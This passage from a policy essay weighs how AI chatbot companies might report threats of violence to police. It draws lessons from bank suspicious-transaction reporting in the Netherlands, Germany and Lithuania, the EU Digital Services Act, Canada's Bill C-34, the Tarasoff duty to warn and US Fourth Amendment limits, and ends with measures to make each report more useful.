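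About half of the suspicious transactions, and four fifths of the case files, concerned people whom investigators had already registered as suspects. The unit checks its database for their names and sometimes finds bank accounts or associates that the investigators had missed. Its own investigations produced 37,545 suspicious transactions, or about 1.2% of the number reported. These investigations are the most likely to find a new suspect, and they depend heavily on staff. The number of case files they produced fell by 15% in 2025, which the unit attributes partly to the departure of experienced investigators. A low pass-on rate may therefore mean that most reports were worthless, or that staff didn't have time to find the useful ones.

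A single instruction from a regulator can also sharply increase the number of reports. Dutch credit card companies reported 10,771 transactions in 2023 and over 420,000 in 2024, because the central bank had told them to report all forms of fraud, including past cases.

### Germany's hidden backlog

Germany's unit became notorious for its backlog of unprocessed reports. After officials admitted that the backlog had reached about 101,000, the unit's director resigned and 120 employees began working on it full time. Little more than a month later, officials said it was below 38,000, according to Vedrenne's *Amid Deep Skepticism, German Officials Claim Success Against STR Backlog*. If the work took five weeks, each employee dealt with a report about every 23 minutes.

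In February 2023 the finance ministry told members of parliament that work on the backlog had turned up another 188,860 reports, according to a Bundestag document. The ministry had not mentioned the problem when the members visited the unit the previous September. It also had not told the Financial Action Task Force, the international body then evaluating Germany's defences against money laundering.

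A public body that filters reports can reduce the load on police but build up a backlog that nobody else can see. Banks had already filed their reports, and investigators did not know about the ones that had never reached them. Any such body should publish how many reports are waiting, how old they are, and how many it passes on.

By 2024, Germany's financial intelligence unit (FIU) seemed to have returned to normal. Vedrenne's *German FIU Rights Ship, Reconciles with Law Enforcement* says that the unit attributed a 4% fall in reports in 2023 to putting quality before quantity. The unit has also issued guidance on the kinds of activity that banks often report without any concrete suspicion. But PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* says that reports rose by 41% in 2025, while the number of analyses that the unit sent on fell by 24%.

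| | Netherlands, 2025 | Germany, 2025 | Lithuania, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | Over 3 million transactions | 374,693 reports | About 102,000 reports |
| Selected | 92,043 transactions declared suspicious | 67,024 analyses sent to other authorities | 21,295 reports assigned for detailed analysis |
| Selected as a share of received | 3% | 18% | 21% |
| Same share in 2024 | 3.4% | 33% | Not available |

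The three percentages are not comparable. The German reports contained about 3.2 million transactions, so the German and Dutch units had similar amounts to sort. One German analysis may also draw on several reports. The Lithuanian figure, from FCIS's *Money laundering prevention*, covers reports that analysts at the country's financial crime service were to examine, before any decision to pass them on. The service links the growth in reports partly to banks' use of AI, so more public filters may soon face Germany's problem.

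Germany's unit explains the fall from 33% to 18% by saying that it now concentrates on riskier cases and analyses them in more depth. That may be true, but an overstretched unit would produce the same numbers, and PayTechLaw points out that the annual report does not mention delays or capacity limits.

### A public filter for threats of violence

The Dutch model could let companies report more users without flooding the police. Suppose the company in the worked example uses its loose detector but marks the 272 reports that would also have met its strict threshold. Those go straight to the police. The other 1,804, of which four are true, go to a public body that checks each name against police records and passes on only the reports about people with a record of violence. If half of the dangerous people and 5% of the harmless ones have such a record, the body passes on two true reports and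 90 false ones.

The police then receive 364 reports, well within their capacity of 500, and 74 of them are true. The checks take about 180 hours at six minutes each. Compared with the strict setting, the state gets the names of 1,800 more harmless people to find two additional dangerous people. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially if the body kept the names. It would be easier to accept if the company's weak reports were stronger than the example assumes, which may be the case if trained staff have already found them worrying.

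Speed is a harder problem. A Dutch analyst can spend weeks on a case file because the money has usually moved already. A body that filtered threats would have to work within hours and send urgent cases to the police without waiting for its own analysis.

### Duties to report

Since February 2024, Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required all hosting services to promptly inform the authorities of the country concerned when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If a service cannot identify the country, it can inform Europol, the EU's police agency. The crime may be past, present or likely, and suspicion is enough, so the standard is lower than OpenAI's and does not require the danger to be imminent. Another article rules out any general duty to monitor users.

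It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, meaning one that stores information at the user's request. A company that keeps its users' conversations arguably fits, but the drafters were thinking of web hosts and social networks. The Act also does not include Article 18 notices among the figures that companies must publish. There seems to be no EU-wide total, so other governments can learn very little from Europe about how many reports such a duty produces or how many are useful.

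Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would not require chatbot companies to notify the police of threats, but they would have to publish any criteria they use to decide when to do so, how many notifications they make and in what circumstances (Geist, 2026, *Everything All At Once*). A review after five years would recommend whether to make notification compulsory. A new Digital Safety Commission could also issue guidance on when companies should contact the police (GALA, *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*).

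If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. That could help some people whom a police visit would only frighten. A crisis worker can also ask the user questions, which a company reviewer normally can't.

The bill is not yet law. By 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so the minister will largely decide which amendments succeed. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler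 Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). In September she asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026)). The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George instead asked for a ban on AI tools for children under 16. Such a ban would not have covered the killer, who was at least 17 when OpenAI closed her account.

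Geist compares parts of the Canadian bill with California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots. Both state laws focus on users at risk of suicide or self-harm and require companies to direct them to crisis services. Neither requires a company to tell the police about a planned attack.

A court could also create a duty by analogy with therapists. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Cheon and colleagues cite Lior's (2026) proposal that AI companies could owe a similar, narrow duty, decided case by case. California's current rule for therapists applies only when a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. An equivalent rule for chatbots would have covered the Brazilian farmer's son but, based on published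 accounts, not the students at Tumbler Ridge.

Therapists' duty to warn is an imperfect model for AI companies, because a therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant and can arrange treatment, while a company has a transcript and perhaps an email address. The evidence that compulsory warnings reduce violence is also poor. Griffin Edwards's study found that laws requiring them were associated with more homicides.

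### What each side wants

Giansante argues for enforceable reporting duties like those of banks and health professionals, because companies that set their own thresholds and face no consequences will tend to do nothing. That was true of OpenAI in June 2025, but it fits less well now. OpenAI has since loosened its reporting criteria without a law requiring it to, and according to O'Leary it began that work before the killings. Thirty years of bank reports also suggest that penalties for failing to report can produce large numbers of weak reports.

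Geist opposes compulsory reporting because it would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He prefers to make companies disclose their policies, as the bill does. Disclosure is the better first step, since nobody yet knows how many referrals are accurate. But a count of notifications won't show how many are accurate, so the five-year review will be of little use unless the police record the outcome of each one.

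Some civil liberties advocates think even the present bill goes too far. An Epoch Times article, which the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms reposted, warns that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will make companies too cautious. This worry is reasonable for the duty to interrupt conversations. It applies less to police reports, because the bill sets no penalty for failing to make one, though companies could come to feel that official guidance is compulsory.

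OpenAI has offered to work with the Canadian government and the rest of the industry on best practices for referrals, while stressing its users' privacy. In the letter, O'Leary does not ask for a legal duty to report, but promises direct contacts with Canadian police, which would save time whoever does the filtering. The American officers who complained about "trash" tips want reports they can use, so a duty to send more reports would not address their complaint. For bereaved families, MediaPolicy.ca notes, the alternative to regulation is to sue after the harm is done. Such a lawsuit can still force a company to explain one decision.

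### Why American law can't simply order companies to search

In the United States, requiring companies to report what they already know is legally much safer than requiring them to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a company can scan conversations for its own reasons and give the police what it finds without a warrant.

If a statute ordered the company to scan, a defendant could argue that the company had searched on the government's behalf. Even strong encouragement from the government may be enough to support that argument. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railway companies' drug tests as government searches, although some of the rules only permitted the tests. The Court's reason was that the government had removed legal barriers to the testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

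A government search of private messages normally requires a warrant, based on evidence about a particular person or account. If a law made companies scan everyone's messages, almost everyone would be searched without such evidence. A court could then exclude the flagged conversation from a trial, along with whatever the police found because of it, such as a rifle in the user's bedroom. Without that evidence, prosecutors might be unable to convict the attackers the law was meant to stop.

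This danger is limited because courts might accept evidence that officers gathered in good-faith reliance on the statute before a judge struck it down, or create an exception for urgent threats to life. Even if the evidence is excluded and the prosecution fails, officers who interrupt an attack will still have saved lives.

The law on child abuse material avoids the constitutional problem because it does not require companies to search for such material. Congress can, however, require banks to monitor accounts, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank's records of their transactions. The contents of a private conversation have a much stronger claim to Fourth Amendment protection.

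This limits how far lawmakers can copy the banks' duty to report what they have "reason to suspect". A company liable for threats it should have noticed would have to scan to protect itself, and defendants would argue that the law had compelled the scan. A duty based on actual knowledge avoids most of that risk, but it gives companies an incentive to scan less.

### Raising the value of each report

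Companies and agencies can make reports more useful without deciding who should filter them or where the threshold should be. They have already tried most of the obvious measures, but seldom in a way that let them measure the effect cleanly.

| Measure | Where somebody has tried it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Standard format | German reports on money laundering, compulsory since March 2026 | Too early to tell |
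| Urgency labels | Hospital alerts, CyberTipline reports | Practicable, but no proof that they prevent missed emergencies |
| Human review before sending | Amazon's scans of training data | Staff rejected 99.6% of the flagged files |
| Outcome feedback | German prosecutors | Plenty of feedback, but too coarse |
| Published error rates | Companies scanning for child abuse in the EU | Methods too different to compare |
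| Funding tied to volume | Apparently nowhere | Unknown |

Human review is the best-supported way to filter reports. It also lets police view some reported images without a warrant. But Amazon's files were unusually easy to review because a reviewer could see what each one showed. People reviewing threats will remove fewer false reports and dismiss some true ones.

A standard format is easy to adopt. The Dutch financial intelligence unit is one of 75 that use the same reporting system, goAML, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2025*. Using the same system doesn't ensure that reports contain the right details, so Germany has added compulsory fields, and its system rejects any report that leaves one blank. Rejecting incomplete reports is sensible for suspicious property sales, but a form for threats of violence should accept them and show the officer what is missing, because a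 company may know that an attack is planned for tonight without knowing where the user lives.

To discourage companies from marking everything urgent, an agency could publish the share of each company's urgent reports that officers also judged urgent. If a company's share was low, officers would no longer review its urgent reports first.

Outcome feedback matters most for setting the threshold, because a company can't learn its precision without it. German prosecutors sent the FIU 41,743 notices in 2025, and about 96% concerned cases they had discontinued. The unit replies that its reports often help with investigations of the underlying crime, so a discontinued case is not necessarily a failure. The notices can't show whether the reports were useful, because "discontinued" covers both innocent customers and guilty ones whom prosecutors could not convict. For threats, officers should at least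 distinguish harmless users, real dangers, and cases where they could not tell. They could send companies these results in periodic batches, without naming anybody.

Companies could then publish error rates based on what the police found rather than on how many users appealed. They would first need a common method for measuring them, because otherwise a company that investigated its mistakes thoroughly would look worse than one that didn't.

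Tying funding to report volume would make companies pay for some of the work they cause and let triage capacity grow with the number of reports. OpenAI could easily afford the charge for its present number of police referrals. A fee for each report, as Takáts proposed for banks, would be a mistake for threats to life, because it would let a company save money by not reporting a planned shooting. An annual levy based on a company's number of users would avoid that incentive, and a surcharge could apply to reports that left out details the company had.
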